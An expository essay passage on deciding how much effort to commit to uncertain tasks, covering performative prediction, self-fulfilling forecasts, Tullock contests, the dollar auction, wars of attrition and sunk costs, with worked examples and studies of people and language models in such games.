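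In some explanations, the models treated the odds as something they could influence. For instance, after two $5 bets won and two $10 bets lost, Claude 3.5 Haiku inferred that smaller bets might help. Other explanations mentioned a need to recover losses. Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only for a pattern of behaviour and don't claim that the models feel any craving.

Telling the models that the game lost money on average, and that stopping immediately was best, helped most of those that had been going bankrupt. In games with a $70 limit where the models chose their bets, it cut bankruptcies from 32% to 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 15% to zero for Gemma. Llama still went bankrupt 47% of the time, down from 82%.

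All six are small or older models, so these rates are a poor guide to today's best agents. The game also can't show whether a model would commit too much to a task where effort improves the odds and trying harder after a failure may be sensible. To test this, an experimenter would have to vary how much effort helps and see whether the model's spending changes with it.

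## Allowing for forecasts that change the effort they predict

In the last section, an investor settled on a stake of 12.5%, expected to win 56.25% of the time, and did. A larger stake would have earned more, but the investor had no reason to doubt its forecast, because the results matched it. The investor had used the forecast to choose the stake, and the stake had then determined the odds. The same loop can arise whenever someone uses a forecast of success to decide how hard to try.

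Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe a self-fulfilling medical forecast and a self-defeating one. In the first case, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, so doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies. The death seems to confirm the forecast, even if treatment would have worked. In the second, a model predicts that a patient will probably be readmitted soon after discharge, so staff arrange follow-up care, which keeps the patient well. Anyone who graded the models only on accuracy would prefer the first, although the second did more good.

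### Several accurate forecasts for one project

A project can have more than one accurate forecast. Suppose a manager gives each project one unit of effort per percentage point of its forecast chance of success. Each project is worth 100 and has the S-shaped success curve from earlier, p(e) = e²/(e² + 900).

| Forecast | Effort given | Actual chance of success | Net value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
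| 8% | 8 | 6.6% | −1.4 |
| 10% | 10 | 10% | 0 |
| 12% | 12 | 13.8% | 1.8 |
| 44% | 44 | 68.3% | 24.3 |
| 90% | 90 | 90% | 0 |

Forecasts of 0%, 10% and 90% are each exactly right if the manager acts on them. If the manager keeps replacing the forecast with the latest success rate, a forecast that starts at 12% rises to 14%, then 17%, then 25%, and eventually reaches 90%. One that starts at 8% falls towards zero. Two managers with identical projects could therefore reach opposite opinions of them, each supported by years of records.

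This manager earns nothing under any of the three accurate forecasts, because the manager always commits exactly what the project is worth at the forecast odds. To get the manager to commit the best amount, about 44 units, a forecaster would have to report a 44% chance of success for a project that would then succeed 68% of the time. Better forecasting can't fix this, because the fault is in the rule that turns forecasts into effort.

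### Stable and optimal choices

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave the loop a general mathematical form. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. Their main example is a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ be whatever the decision maker chooses, such as the settings of a predictive model or the size of a stake. The *distribution map*, D(θ), gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes when the decision maker uses θ. It has the causal reading that p(e) needs, since it describes what would happen if someone set θ to that value. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly θ does when the outcome is z. The *performative risk* is the average loss once the effect of θ on the outcomes counts:

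PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

A choice is *performatively optimal* if it makes this as small as possible:

θ_PO = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

A choice is *performatively stable* if it is best for the outcomes that it produces itself:

θ_PS = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ_PS)

The formulas differ only in the last term. The second formula holds the outcomes fixed while comparing alternatives. However long an agent at a stable choice studies its results, it will find no alternative that would have done better at those odds, but it may still be missing one that would have improved the odds.

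For example, suppose an agent stakes an amount s, between 0 and 1, at even payoffs. Raising the money costs it s²/2, and a larger stake improves its chance of winning:

p(s) = 0.55 + 0.2s

The agent's expected profit is s × (2p − 1) − s²/2. If the agent takes p as fixed, the best stake is 2p − 1. The table shows an agent that starts with the odds for a stake of zero and then always uses the odds it last observed.

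| Round | Odds assumed | Stake | Actual odds | Expected profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 55.0% | 0.100 | 57.0% | 0.0090 |
| 2 | 57.0% | 0.140 | 57.8% | 0.0120 |
| 3 | 57.8% | 0.156 | 58.1% | 0.0132 |
| 4 | 58.1% | 0.162 | 58.2% | 0.0136 |
| Eventually | 58.3% | 0.167 | 58.3% | 0.0139 |

The stable stake is 1/6, with a profit of about 0.014. An agent that accounts for its own influence on the odds puts p(s) into the profit formula before choosing a stake, which reduces the formula to 0.1s − 0.1s². The best stake is then 1/2, where the agent wins 65% of the time and makes a profit of 0.025.

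An agent that started with a stake of 1/2 and kept adjusting to its results would gradually cut its stake to 1/6. It would first see odds of 65%, calculate that a stake of 0.3 is best at those odds, and expect a profit of 0.045. But the smaller stake would lower the odds to 61% and the profit to 0.021. The agent would then cut its stake to 0.22, and so on, each time expecting the cut to increase its profit.

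When an agent's choice is itself a forecast, the best forecast may be inaccurate. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. To put numbers on their example, suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and every 5 points added to the forecast raise the chance of heads by 1 point. A forecast of 75% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. But a forecast of 83% gives the smallest average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. A more lopsided coin is easier to predict, and this reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

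### When repeated adjustment settles down

The stake example converges because the odds respond only mildly to the stake. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining, which means always switching to the best choice for the latest outcomes, converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

The *sensitivity*, ε, is the most that the distribution of outcomes can move for each unit of change in θ. The loss must curve upwards at a rate of at least γ, which keeps the best choice from changing abruptly, and its slope must change at a rate of at most β as θ or z changes. Researchers often combine the three as ρ = εβ/γ, which must be below 1. In the stake example, γ and β are both 1. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, raising the stake by 0.1 raises the average outcome by 0.04, so ε and ρ are both 0.4. Each round therefore shrinks the distance to the stable stake to 40% of its previous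 value.

Now suppose that larger stakes lower the odds, with p(s) = 0.55 − 0.6s, so that ρ is 1.2. An agent that starts with no stake sees odds of 55% and raises its stake to 0.1. That lowers the odds to 49%, so it drops its stake back to zero, and the cycle repeats. The agent never reaches the stable stake of about 0.045.

Sometimes there is no stable point. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, an event never happens if its forecast probability is one half or more and always happens if the forecast is lower, so retraining would make the forecast alternate between 0 and 1. A hospital would come close to this if a risk score of 50% or more triggered follow-up care that always worked.

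Perdomo and colleagues also show that a stable choice is at most 2Lε/γ from an optimal one, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the outcome. This guarantee is weak in the stake example, where stakes run from 0 to 1. The limit is 0.8, and the true gap is a third.

The guarantee does not hold for the research agent. If the agent treats its chance of success, p, as fixed, its net value, p × V − e, falls in a straight line as e increases. With no curvature, γ is zero, and the best effort is zero whatever p is. Zero effort then produces a zero chance of success. The only performatively stable commitment is therefore zero, as in the argument for never trying, even though the optimal commitment is still 34.7 units.

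Game theory has names for both solutions. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's choice is best given what the others are doing. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, a leader commits first, knowing how the others will respond. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) matches stable points with Nash equilibria and optimal points with Stackelberg equilibria. We can treat the odds as a second player that always responds to the stake with p(s). A stake of 1/6 is then the Nash solution, because it is the best response to the odds it produces. A stake of 1/2 is the Stackelberg solution, because the agent chooses it knowing how the odds will respond. An agent that spends its effort before the outcome is settled is the leader, so it gives up value and gains nothing by treating the odds as already set.

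### What the 2026 results add

Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2026 that when ρ is above 1, finding even an approximately stable point is *PPAD-complete*, which makes it as hard as finding Nash equilibria in general games. Computer scientists doubt that any fast method exists for such problems. The result holds when ρ is barely above 1, the loss is quadratic and outcomes respond linearly.

The difficulty comes from choosing many quantities at once. An agent choosing a single stake can find a stable one by repeatedly halving the range, provided the odds change smoothly. There is generally no such shortcut for dividing effort among hundreds of tasks that affect one another.

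In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid the difficulty by letting the decision maker pick at random from several choices. They use *no-regret* algorithms, whose average loss approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight, however the outcomes arise. If a learner runs one of these algorithms for long enough and then picks at random among all its past choices, the resulting mixture is close to stable. The proof requires bounded losses but assumes nothing about the distribution map, which may be discontinuous or depend on the whole history of past choices.

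One such algorithm retrains on all past results instead of only the latest. In the example where the stake cycled between 0 and 0.1, an agent that averages all the odds it has seen stakes 0, 0.1, 0.04, 0.044 and 0.045 in the first five rounds, ignoring chance variation. By the fifth round, it has practically reached the stable stake.

This is a good way for an agent learning from its own record to stop its estimates from swinging, but it doesn't lead to the best level of effort. In hindsight, with each outcome held fixed, zero effort would always have earned the most, as in the argument for never trying. If the research agent applied a no-regret algorithm to this loss, its average effort would have to shrink to zero. Farina and Perdomo note that stable solutions can, in the worst case, have the highest performative risk, and they leave open what would make them optimal.

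To find the optimal choice, an agent needs information about the outcomes of choices it hasn't been making. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for finding that choice and sorts them by how much the decision maker has to know. The last column of the table below applies each method to effort.

| Method | What it requires | Equivalent for an agent sizing effort |
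|---|---|---|
| Explore different choices and narrow the search | Similar choices have similar effects, and real trials are affordable | Repeat a type of task at different budgets |
| Fit a model of the distribution map, then optimise | The true map resembles some model in the family | Fit a success curve, then apply the marginal condition |
| Follow the slope of the performative risk | A formula for the outcome probabilities with parameters the agent can estimate | Include the benefit from better odds in each adjustment |
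| Learn how each forecast affects its own case | No forecast affects any other case | Record results by effort, for tasks that don't share a budget |

The third method shows which term retraining leaves out. In the first stake example, the slope of the true profit is (2p − 1) − s + 0.4s. An agent that takes the odds as fixed uses only the first two terms and stops at a stake of 1/6. The last term is the gain from improving the odds, and including it raises the stake to 1/2.

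All of these methods need data collected under different models, because records from a single model don't show what would have happened under a different model's forecasts. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a distribution map by deploying a range of models in the real world, and most experiments add an invented response to an ordinary dataset. So although the theory is well developed, there is little evidence of how well the methods work in practice. An agent deciding how much effort to commit has an easier problem than a bank, because it can set its own budget and has only one curve to learn.

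### May an agent believe it will succeed because believing helps?

In the examples so far, a forecast changes the odds by changing a stake or a budget. A person's confidence may also affect the odds directly. In *The Will to Believe* (1896), the philosopher William James defended believing more than the evidence supports in cases where "faith in a fact can help create the fact". Elsewhere he imagined a climber in the Alps who can escape only by making a dangerous leap, and who is more likely to succeed if confident.

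James's idea covers two situations. In the manager's example, the forecasts of 0% and 90% were each accurate once the manager had acted on them. The manager can choose between them on practical grounds without going against the evidence, because the evidence will support whichever one the manager adopts. But suppose the climber's chance is 30% with no confidence and rises steadily to 90% with complete confidence. Then only 75% confidence matches the climber's actual chance. Complete confidence gives the climber a better chance of surviving, but it is still overconfidence, since one leap in ten will fail.

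Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, defends believing against the evidence on other grounds. Someone decides to quit smoking, knowing that most people who quit for good need many attempts, and has no special reason to expect to do better. Believing they will quit means ignoring this evidence, but if they believe they will probably fail, Marušić argues, their decision isn't serious, and it is hard to see why they would move their dinner reservation to the non-smoking section. He rejects the reply that they can intend to quit without believing that they will, because someone who expects to keep smoking ought to plan for that instead. He concludes that they should believe they will quit, provided that deciding to quit is rational, because what they will do is up to them and so the standards of practical reasoning apply to the belief.

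One objection is that the smoker's doctor has the same statistics and ought to doubt the decision. Marušić agrees that the doctor should. In a later chapter, *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler ask how people can take evidence into account when they decide without turning the decision into a prediction of what they will do. But people's past decisions are some evidence of how firmly they will keep the next one, and someone who must plan around the smoker would be unwise to ignore it.

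Even if Marušić is right, his argument might justify the research agent in believing "I will keep working until I have spent 35 units", because the agent controls how much effort it spends. But it doesn't justify the belief "I will find a proof", since whether 35 units are enough depends on the problem.

In *Grit*, Morton and Paul argue that people often quit because setbacks have persuaded them that more effort won't work, rather than because their willpower has run out. Gritty people have what Morton and Paul call "epistemic resilience", which means they require stronger evidence than an impartial observer would before they lower their expectations of success. Morton and Paul think this can be rational within limits, since the same evidence often permits more than one reasonable conclusion, and a person may then favour a way of reasoning that helps them persevere. How far it is rational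 depends partly on whether the person faces severe scarcity or oppression.

Resilience can lead an agent to continue at a loss, however. After 30 units without success, the earlier agent's estimates implied that another 30 had only a 20% chance of succeeding. With a prize of 100, continuing loses 10 on average. If the agent resists the evidence and keeps its original 30% chance that the task is impossible, instead of raising it to 60%, it will put the chance of success at 35% and expect to gain 5. The evidence here has a definite numerical meaning, which leaves little room for a more hopeful reading. Morton and Paul's defence is stronger for a novelist with three rejection letters, who can only guess what they imply.

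*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) raises the further problem of how their account can reconcile a person's reasoning before a commitment with the reasoning after it. Suppose that waiting for rescue gives the climber an 80% chance of survival. If the climber has an accurate 75% confidence in the leap, waiting is better. If the climber is completely confident, the leap succeeds 90% of the time and is the better choice. To recognize this, the climber has to use the 90% figure when deciding and then believe 100% when jumping. Someone who could only ever hold the inflated belief would also leap when the chance of rescue was 95%, even though waiting would then be safer.

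### Forecasting success at each level of effort

More practically, the agent can use the estimates it should already have written down, one for each level of effort. These estimates don't depend on how much effort it chooses, so acting on them can't make them true or false, and the loop disappears. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest the same remedy for the bank, which could forecast the risk of default separately for each interest rate. Doctors could likewise ask for a patient's chance of survival with continued treatment and without it. The manager in the earlier example would see the whole S-shaped curve and choose 44 units.

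This also removes much of the pressure to believe in success. An agent with a 35% chance of winning 100 units should be willing to spend 20, even though it will probably fail, as long as it believes the effort improves its odds enough to justify the spending. AI agents already tend to underestimate what a task will take, so an operator has little reason to encourage extra confidence.

One weakness of conditional forecasts is the lack of varied data. If doctors always withdraw treatment from patients with high risk scores, nobody learns how many of those patients treatment would have saved. Similarly, an agent that never spends more than 10 units of effort on tasks it considers hopeless can't find out whether 40 units would have been enough. It should sometimes spend more than its forecast justifies, on tasks chosen at random, to learn how effort changes the odds of success.

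The other weakness is that the forecast may affect the outcome in ways other than through effort. The climber's confidence changes the leap, and a borrower who learns how the bank scores applicants may change their finances to score better. The forecast then has to be conditional on what people believe or know as well as on how much effort they make.

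## Sizing effort against rivals whose effort also counts

A competing agent needs more than a forecast for each level of its own effort, because its chance of success also depends on how much its rivals spend. Suppose two laboratories are looking for the same proof and only the first to find it gets the prize. Spending 25 units might give one laboratory an even chance this year but only a one in three chance next year, because the other has doubled its budget. Rivals also choose how much to spend partly by guessing what the agent will do.

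### Success as a share of total effort

A *contest success function* is a rule that turns everyone's effort into chances of winning. In the version that the economist Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980, effort works like raffle tickets. An agent that spends e against rivals who together spend R wins with probability

p = e / (e + R)

If the prize is V and each unit of effort costs 1, the agent's net value is V × e/(e + R) − e. With R held fixed, setting the marginal return equal to the marginal cost gives

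V × R / (e + R)² = 1

so the agent's best reply is e = √(V × R) − R, or nothing if that is negative. In the Nash equilibrium of n identical agents, each spends the same amount e, so R is (n − 1)e and the total is ne. Substituting these into the condition gives

e = V(n − 1)/n²

The table shows the equilibrium for a prize of 100.

| Agents | Effort by each | Total effort | Chance for each | Net value for each |
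|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 25% | 6.25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 10% | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 1% | 0.01 |

Each agent spends less as rivals join, but total spending rises towards the value of the prize, and in some contests reaches it. *Search Contests* (2026) considers employers who each pay to interview candidates until they accept one, and the employer with the best hire wins a prize. With no limit on interviews, total spending on search equals the prize on average, whatever the distribution of talent. With four employers, a prize of 100 and a cost of 1 per interview, each employer holds out for a candidate in the top 4%, which takes 25 interviews on average. AI agents are in much the same position when they can retry a problem as often as they like and only the best answer wins.

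Agents that value the prize less, or have higher effort costs, may do best to stay out. Suppose two agents value the prize at 100 and a third values it at 40. The first two spend 50 between them, so the third agent's first unit of effort would add only 40/50, or 0.8, to its expected prize, which is less than the unit it spends. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) gives the general condition for three agents. An agent should stay out if its cost per unit of effort, divided by the value it puts on the prize, is greater than the sum of the other two agents' ratios. So if all three value the prize equally and the two rivals have the same effort cost, the third can still compete when its cost is somewhat higher than theirs, but not when it is more than twice as high.

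### What one agent gains, another loses

When two agents each put in 25 units of effort, one more unit from either raises that agent's expected prize by about 1, which just offsets the extra effort. But it lowers the other's expected prize by the same amount, so the pair has used a unit of effort for no combined gain. If both had put in 1 unit instead of 25, each would still have had an even chance of winning and would have netted 49 instead of 25.

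But they can't easily stay there, because an agent whose rival spends 1 does best by spending 9, which wins 90% of the time and nets 81. The waste persists because each agent does gain from its own effort. A company that ran or paid for both agents should count only their joint return, and would want almost no effort from either.

This is too bleak for research, where effort also makes it more likely that someone succeeds. Take the exponential curve from the running example, and suppose that every unit either laboratory spends is equally likely to be the one that finds the proof. Someone then succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−E/25), where E is total effort, and if someone does, each laboratory's chance of being the winner is its share of E. In equilibrium, the two laboratories together spend about 56.6 units and find the proof 90% of the time, while a single owner would spend 34.7 and find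 it 75% of the time. The laboratories' combined net value is 33, compared with 40.3 for the single owner, but the extra spending may be a good thing if the proof is worth much more to the public than to the winner.

### The dollar auction

In Tullock's contest, everyone chooses an amount once. When rivals can see each other's spending and respond, they may spend far more than the prize is worth. The classic example is the auction in Shubik (1971), *The Dollar Auction game*. A seller offers a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid and gets nothing.

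Suppose bids go up by 5 cents. A opens at 5 cents, hoping to make 95. B bids 10 cents, hoping to make 90. Once A has bid 50 cents and B 55, the seller will collect more than a dollar, so the bidders are losing money as a pair, though either could still come out ahead. Later A is at 95 cents and B at a dollar. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) explains that A reasons that quitting loses 95 cents, while winning at $1.05 loses only 5. B would then lose a dollar by quitting but perhaps only 10 cents by going on, and so bids $1.10.

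A's 95 cents is gone whether or not A raises, so raising to $1.05 means paying 10 cents more for a chance to win a dollar. That is worthwhile if there is more than a 10% chance that B will quit. The same reasoning applies when the bids have reached $5, so A can keep raising without making a sunk-cost mistake.

If each bidder quits with a probability of 10% at every turn, every raise breaks even on average, and neither bidder can do better with another plan. The seller collects 95 cents on average, but the two bids together exceed a dollar in about 35% of auctions, and the highest bid alone exceeds a dollar in about 12%.

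Shubik had conjectured that the seller could expect a profit in equilibrium. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, prove that no equilibrium gives the seller more than the value of the prize on average. So if sellers regularly make a profit, some bidders are making mistakes. Shubik recommended holding the auction at a party, "when spirits are high". Ødegaard and Zheng also find equilibria in which three bidders stay active, the lowest repeatedly outbids the other two, and all three keep some of the gain.

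Bidders usually make their mistake at the start. A bidder who compares 5 cents with a dollar is assuming that nobody will bid back, when the first bid could begin a bidding war of unknown length. Against a rival who never quits, a bidder loses everything they have unless they stop at a limit, such as 45 cents, which is then all they lose. The bidder has to set the limit beforehand and have some way of keeping to it, because at 45 cents the next raise will look as good as the last one did. It also helps to keep the limit secret, since a rival who knows it can bid 50 cents and take the dollar.

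Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, ran a similar auction with 1,395 people, some paired with each other and some with AI agents. The prize was 100 points, both players paid their final bids, and each pair played 30 rounds. In the typical pair, the winning bid averaged 50, so the two players together paid roughly the value of the prize. The winning bid averaged more than 100 in 14.2% of pairs and at least 200 in 3.8%. Both players finished with a profit in only 14.9% of the all-human pairs, some of which settled into taking turns winning with low bids.

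The logic of the next bid explains only part of this spending. For the typical participant, a little over half of the amount they added to the price came from raising their own bid while already ahead, when they didn't need to bid again to avoid a loss. The rules may also have encouraged some recklessness, since a player whose balance ended below zero simply got no bonus.

### When persistence is an equilibrium

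A *war of attrition* is a contest in which both sides keep using up resources until one quits. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced it in 1974 to model conflicts between animals, as Heller (2026) recounts in *The Sealed-Bid War of Attrition*. Two firms are in a similar contest when both are losing money in a market with room for only one.

Suppose two sides compete for a prize worth 100 to each, and staying in costs each side 1 per day. If the rival has a 1% chance of quitting on any given day, staying another day costs 1 and brings an expected gain of 1, so staying and quitting are equally good. In the equilibrium where both sides behave alike, each therefore quits at a constant rate of about 1% a day. Each spends about 50 on average, so their combined spending equals the value of the prize. In about 14% of these contests, both sides stay in for more than 100 days, and each spends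 more than the prize is worth.

An observer would find it hard to tell whether an agent that keeps competing has good reason to, or is continuing only because of the effort it has already spent. The difference is in how likely the agent thinks its rival is to quit. Persisting on day 101 is reasonable if the rival is still as likely to quit as it was on day 1. But if some rivals are more stubborn than others, one that has lasted 100 days is probably stubborn, and the agent should lower its estimate of the chance that the rival will quit.

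### Why people spend more than the equilibrium

In the first laboratory test of Tullock's contest, in 1989, pairs of people competed for $8. In equilibrium, each would spend $2, but they spent significantly more. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 such studies and found significant overspending in 28 of them. In the median study, people spent 72% more than the equilibrium amount, and the significant results ranged from 10% to 256% more.

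If two players compete for a prize of 100 and each overspends by 72%, each spends 43 instead of 25, and each player's expected net value falls from 25 to 7. With ten players, the same rate of overspending means each spends about 15.5 and loses 5.5 on average. In practice, players in large contests overspend by more than 72%. One experiment that Sheremeta cites found overspending of 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine.

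Simple error accounts for a good deal of the overspending. A thoroughly confused player might pick any amount from zero to their whole budget, so larger budgets should raise average spending. Sheremeta tested this in a four-player contest with an equilibrium spend of 22.5 units. Players who started each round with 60 units spent 29.3 on average, and those who started with 40 spent 21.0. Random choice would have produced averages of 30 and 20. The pattern may not hold for very large budgets, though. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) revisits pooled data from 30 contests in which overspending first rises and then falls as budgets grow relative to the prize.

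Many people also seem to enjoy winning. When Sheremeta offered a prize of zero, more than 40% of participants still paid to compete for it, and they tended to have spent more on real prizes. Some may have bid because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. Other studies find that people care about finishing ahead of their rivals, so they are willing to pay to see a rival lose.

Other explanations for overspending do less well. Risk aversion and loss aversion generally predict too little spending. People's tendency to overrate small chances could explain overspending in large contests, but the same theory predicts two players would spend about 13 units each instead of 25. Wrong guesses about a rival can't explain overspending between two players either, because the best reply to a rival who spends any amount other than 25 is to spend less than 25.

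Sheremeta also points out that players lose little by spending the wrong amount. If three rivals each spend 18.75, a player who spends twice that still makes an average profit of 2.5, compared with 6.25 for matching them. Players also learn little from a single win or loss about whether they spent the right amount. They spent less when they had earned their money beforehand, and when the experimenters divided the prize in proportion to effort instead of drawing a winner. Letting players talk to each other reduced spending the most, usually to almost zero.

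### Language models in contests

It isn't yet clear whether language models overspend as people do. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, looked for published comparisons of models and people in Tullock contests or auctions where every bidder pays, and found none. Ferraz and Houf's AI agents were small neural networks trained on people's bids rather than language models. Even the one trained to favour profitable choices lost 85 points over 30 rounds in its median match, although a few large wins gave it a positive average.

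Evidence from related games is mixed. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid. People tend to bid too much in these auctions, whereas most of the models that departed from the best strategy bid too little. The models in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) tended to end a war of attrition early. But in a conflict game in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), four models went to war in 65% of baseline games. The rate rose to 81.3% with more rivals and to 100% when the models knew the game would last exactly ten periods. Communication reduced it to 42.5%, much as it reduces conflict in human contests.

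In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) tested how models divide a fixed budget against opponents. Each player spread 100 campaign trips over nine states, and whoever made more trips to a state won it. The tournament had 207 strategies from people and 207 from models, and people took all of the top ten places. The best strategies concentrated on about five states and made a few trips to most of the others. Close to even splits made up 27% of the models' strategies, compared with 7% of people's. The models all date from 2025 or earlier. Their total number of trips was fixed, so the tournament can't show whether they would escalate.

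### Committing before the rival does

By committing first, an agent can sometimes change how much effort its rival makes, provided the rival sees the commitment and knows the agent can't take it back. The agent is then a Stackelberg leader.

Committing first gains nothing between equals in Tullock's contest. The leader's best commitment is still 25, and the rival replies with 25. The leader would have to spend 100, the whole prize, to keep the rival out. Unequal agents have more to gain from committing first. In the next table, a strong agent values the prize at 100 and a weak one at 40.

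| Who commits first | Strong agent's effort | Weak agent's effort | Strong agent's net value | Weak agent's net value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 20.4 | 8.2 | 51.0 | 3.3 |
| Strong agent | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Weak agent | 16 | 4 | 64 | 4 |

If the strong agent commits 40, even the weak agent's first unit of effort would bring no net gain, so the weak agent stays out. This deterrence gains the strong agent 9 units. Both agents do better still if the weak one goes first and visibly commits very little, because the strong agent then faces less opposing effort. If the weak agent instead commits 20, the strong agent raises its own effort to 24.7, and the weak agent loses about 2 on average.

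Real rivals may be harder to deter than the formula implies. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports that people respond to contests mostly as theory predicts, including by reducing their effort when they are at a disadvantage. But they exert more effort than theory predicts, even when they have already seen their opponent's effort. A leader that commits 40 to deter a rival may find that the rival enters anyway, for the pleasure of competing.

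In a war of attrition, an agent that could prove it would never quit should win immediately, because its rival would gain nothing by continuing. Commitment is most dangerous when both agents bind themselves before either sees what the other has done, because both then spend until their money runs out. An agent that commits irrevocably also cannot stop if the task turns out to be harder than it thought. It should commit this way only if its rival can still withdraw and has good reason to.

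## Deciding midway whether to continue: what past spending can and cannot tell

An agent that is free to withdraw from a task has to keep deciding whether to continue. It should continue if the best way of continuing is worth more than the outside option, the best thing it could do instead. Both values include only what is still to come.

Past spending cancels out when an agent compares continuing with stopping. Suppose the agent has already spent S, continuing would add a further net value of C, and the outside option would add O. The agent ends with C − S if it continues and O − S if it stops, so continuing is better by C − O, however large S is.

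Doody's *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* describes a person who has paid $100 for an opera ticket but, on the night, would rather stay at home. If they had found the same ticket in the street, they would stay at home without hesitating. If they go only because they paid, they are *honouring sunk costs*.

The value of continuing includes the option to stop later. Suppose a project worth 100 needs another 60 units of effort and has an even chance of working. An agent that must commit all 60 units now would lose 10 on average. But if the first 10 units will show whether the project works, the agent can put in those 10 and add the other 50 only if it does. That plan gains 15 on average, so the agent should continue for now. O'Brien and Folta (2009) make a similar point about firms. A firm that leaves an industry gives up the chance to profit if conditions improve, so it can be right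 to stay even when the expected value of staying, ignoring that option, is negative.

Whether to continue also depends on what the agent is unsure about. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* distinguishes uncertainty about how much work a project needs, which only doing the work resolves, from uncertainty about the prices of labour and materials, which change whether or not the firm works. An agent may be able to pause and learn about prices without spending anything, but it has to spend more to learn how much work the project needs.

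### Progress already made

A task worth 50 that needs 60 units of effort isn't worth starting. But suppose an agent started it because it thought the task needed only 40, and after 20 units it discovers that 40 remain. Finishing now nets 10, so the agent should finish unless it could net more by using those 40 units elsewhere. It will lose 10 overall, but it would lose 20 by stopping.

The 20 units matter here only because they reduced the work that remains. If the agent had spent them on an approach that turned out to be useless, 60 units of work would remain and it should stop. An agent that inherited the same partly finished work without having spent the 20 units should also finish it.

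Biologists studying animals have had to separate progress from past spending. In 1972, Robert Trivers suggested that parents favour the offspring they have already invested more in. Dawkins and Carlisle replied in 1976 that an older offspring is the better prospect because it needs less further care. The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* describes a later test in which mother mice defended their litters according to how many pups they had at the time, not how many they had been nursing.

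Progress is a good reason to continue only if the estimate of the remaining work is sound. Suppose that each time the agent spends 20 more units, it finds that 40 still remain. Finishing will seem to net 10 at every review, yet after 100 units the agent will have spent twice what the task is worth. Its mistake is to keep trusting an estimate that has been wrong five times. The AI models in the BAGEN tests usually underestimated their remaining costs, so an operator should expect this pattern.

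### What failure so far reveals

Effort that has produced no visible progress can still provide information, and what it implies depends on the hazard rate. The next table compares three tasks, each with a prize of 40. The first is the running example, where each unit of effort has the same chance of success. The second is the earlier task with three stages in sequence, where the agent can't see which stage it has reached. The third is like the running example but has a 20% chance of being impossible.

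| Task | Hazard rate | Chance of success in the first 10 units | Chance in the next 10, after 25 have failed | Value of continuing at the start | Value of continuing after 25 have failed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One stage | Constant | 33% | 33% | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Three stages | Rising | 12% | 50% | 15.0 | 26.8 |
| Possibly impossible | Falling | 26% | 20% | 2.6 | 0 |

All three agents have spent 25 units without succeeding. The first has the same prospects as when it started. The second has probably completed a stage or two, so it has more reason to continue than it had to begin. The third should stop, because its failure suggests that the task is impossible.

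McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) conclude in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that people often have good reason to take past spending into account. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, says that the size of a past investment can be irrelevant to the decision only in "the rather special case in which the hazard is exactly constant". That is correct as long as the agent has no better evidence. In the three-stage task, an agent that could see which stage it had reached would learn nothing more from the amount it had spent.

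McAfee and colleagues also say that a greater investment usually means success is closer. This applies better to a building or a book than to repeated attempts at a problem of unknown difficulty, where each failure is a sign that the problem is hard.

### The value of seeing results as they come

In the running example, the prize is 100 and a small amount of further effort, Δ, succeeds with probability Δ/25. It therefore adds 4Δ to the expected prize, which is more than the Δ spent. This remains true after 100 units of unsuccessful effort, so an agent that knows immediately when it has succeeded should keep going until it does.

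With a 1 in 25 chance of success per unit, success takes 25 units on average. An agent that continues until it succeeds always wins the prize of 100, so its expected net value is 100 − 25 = 75. The best up-front commitment, 34.7 units, has an expected net value of only 40.3.

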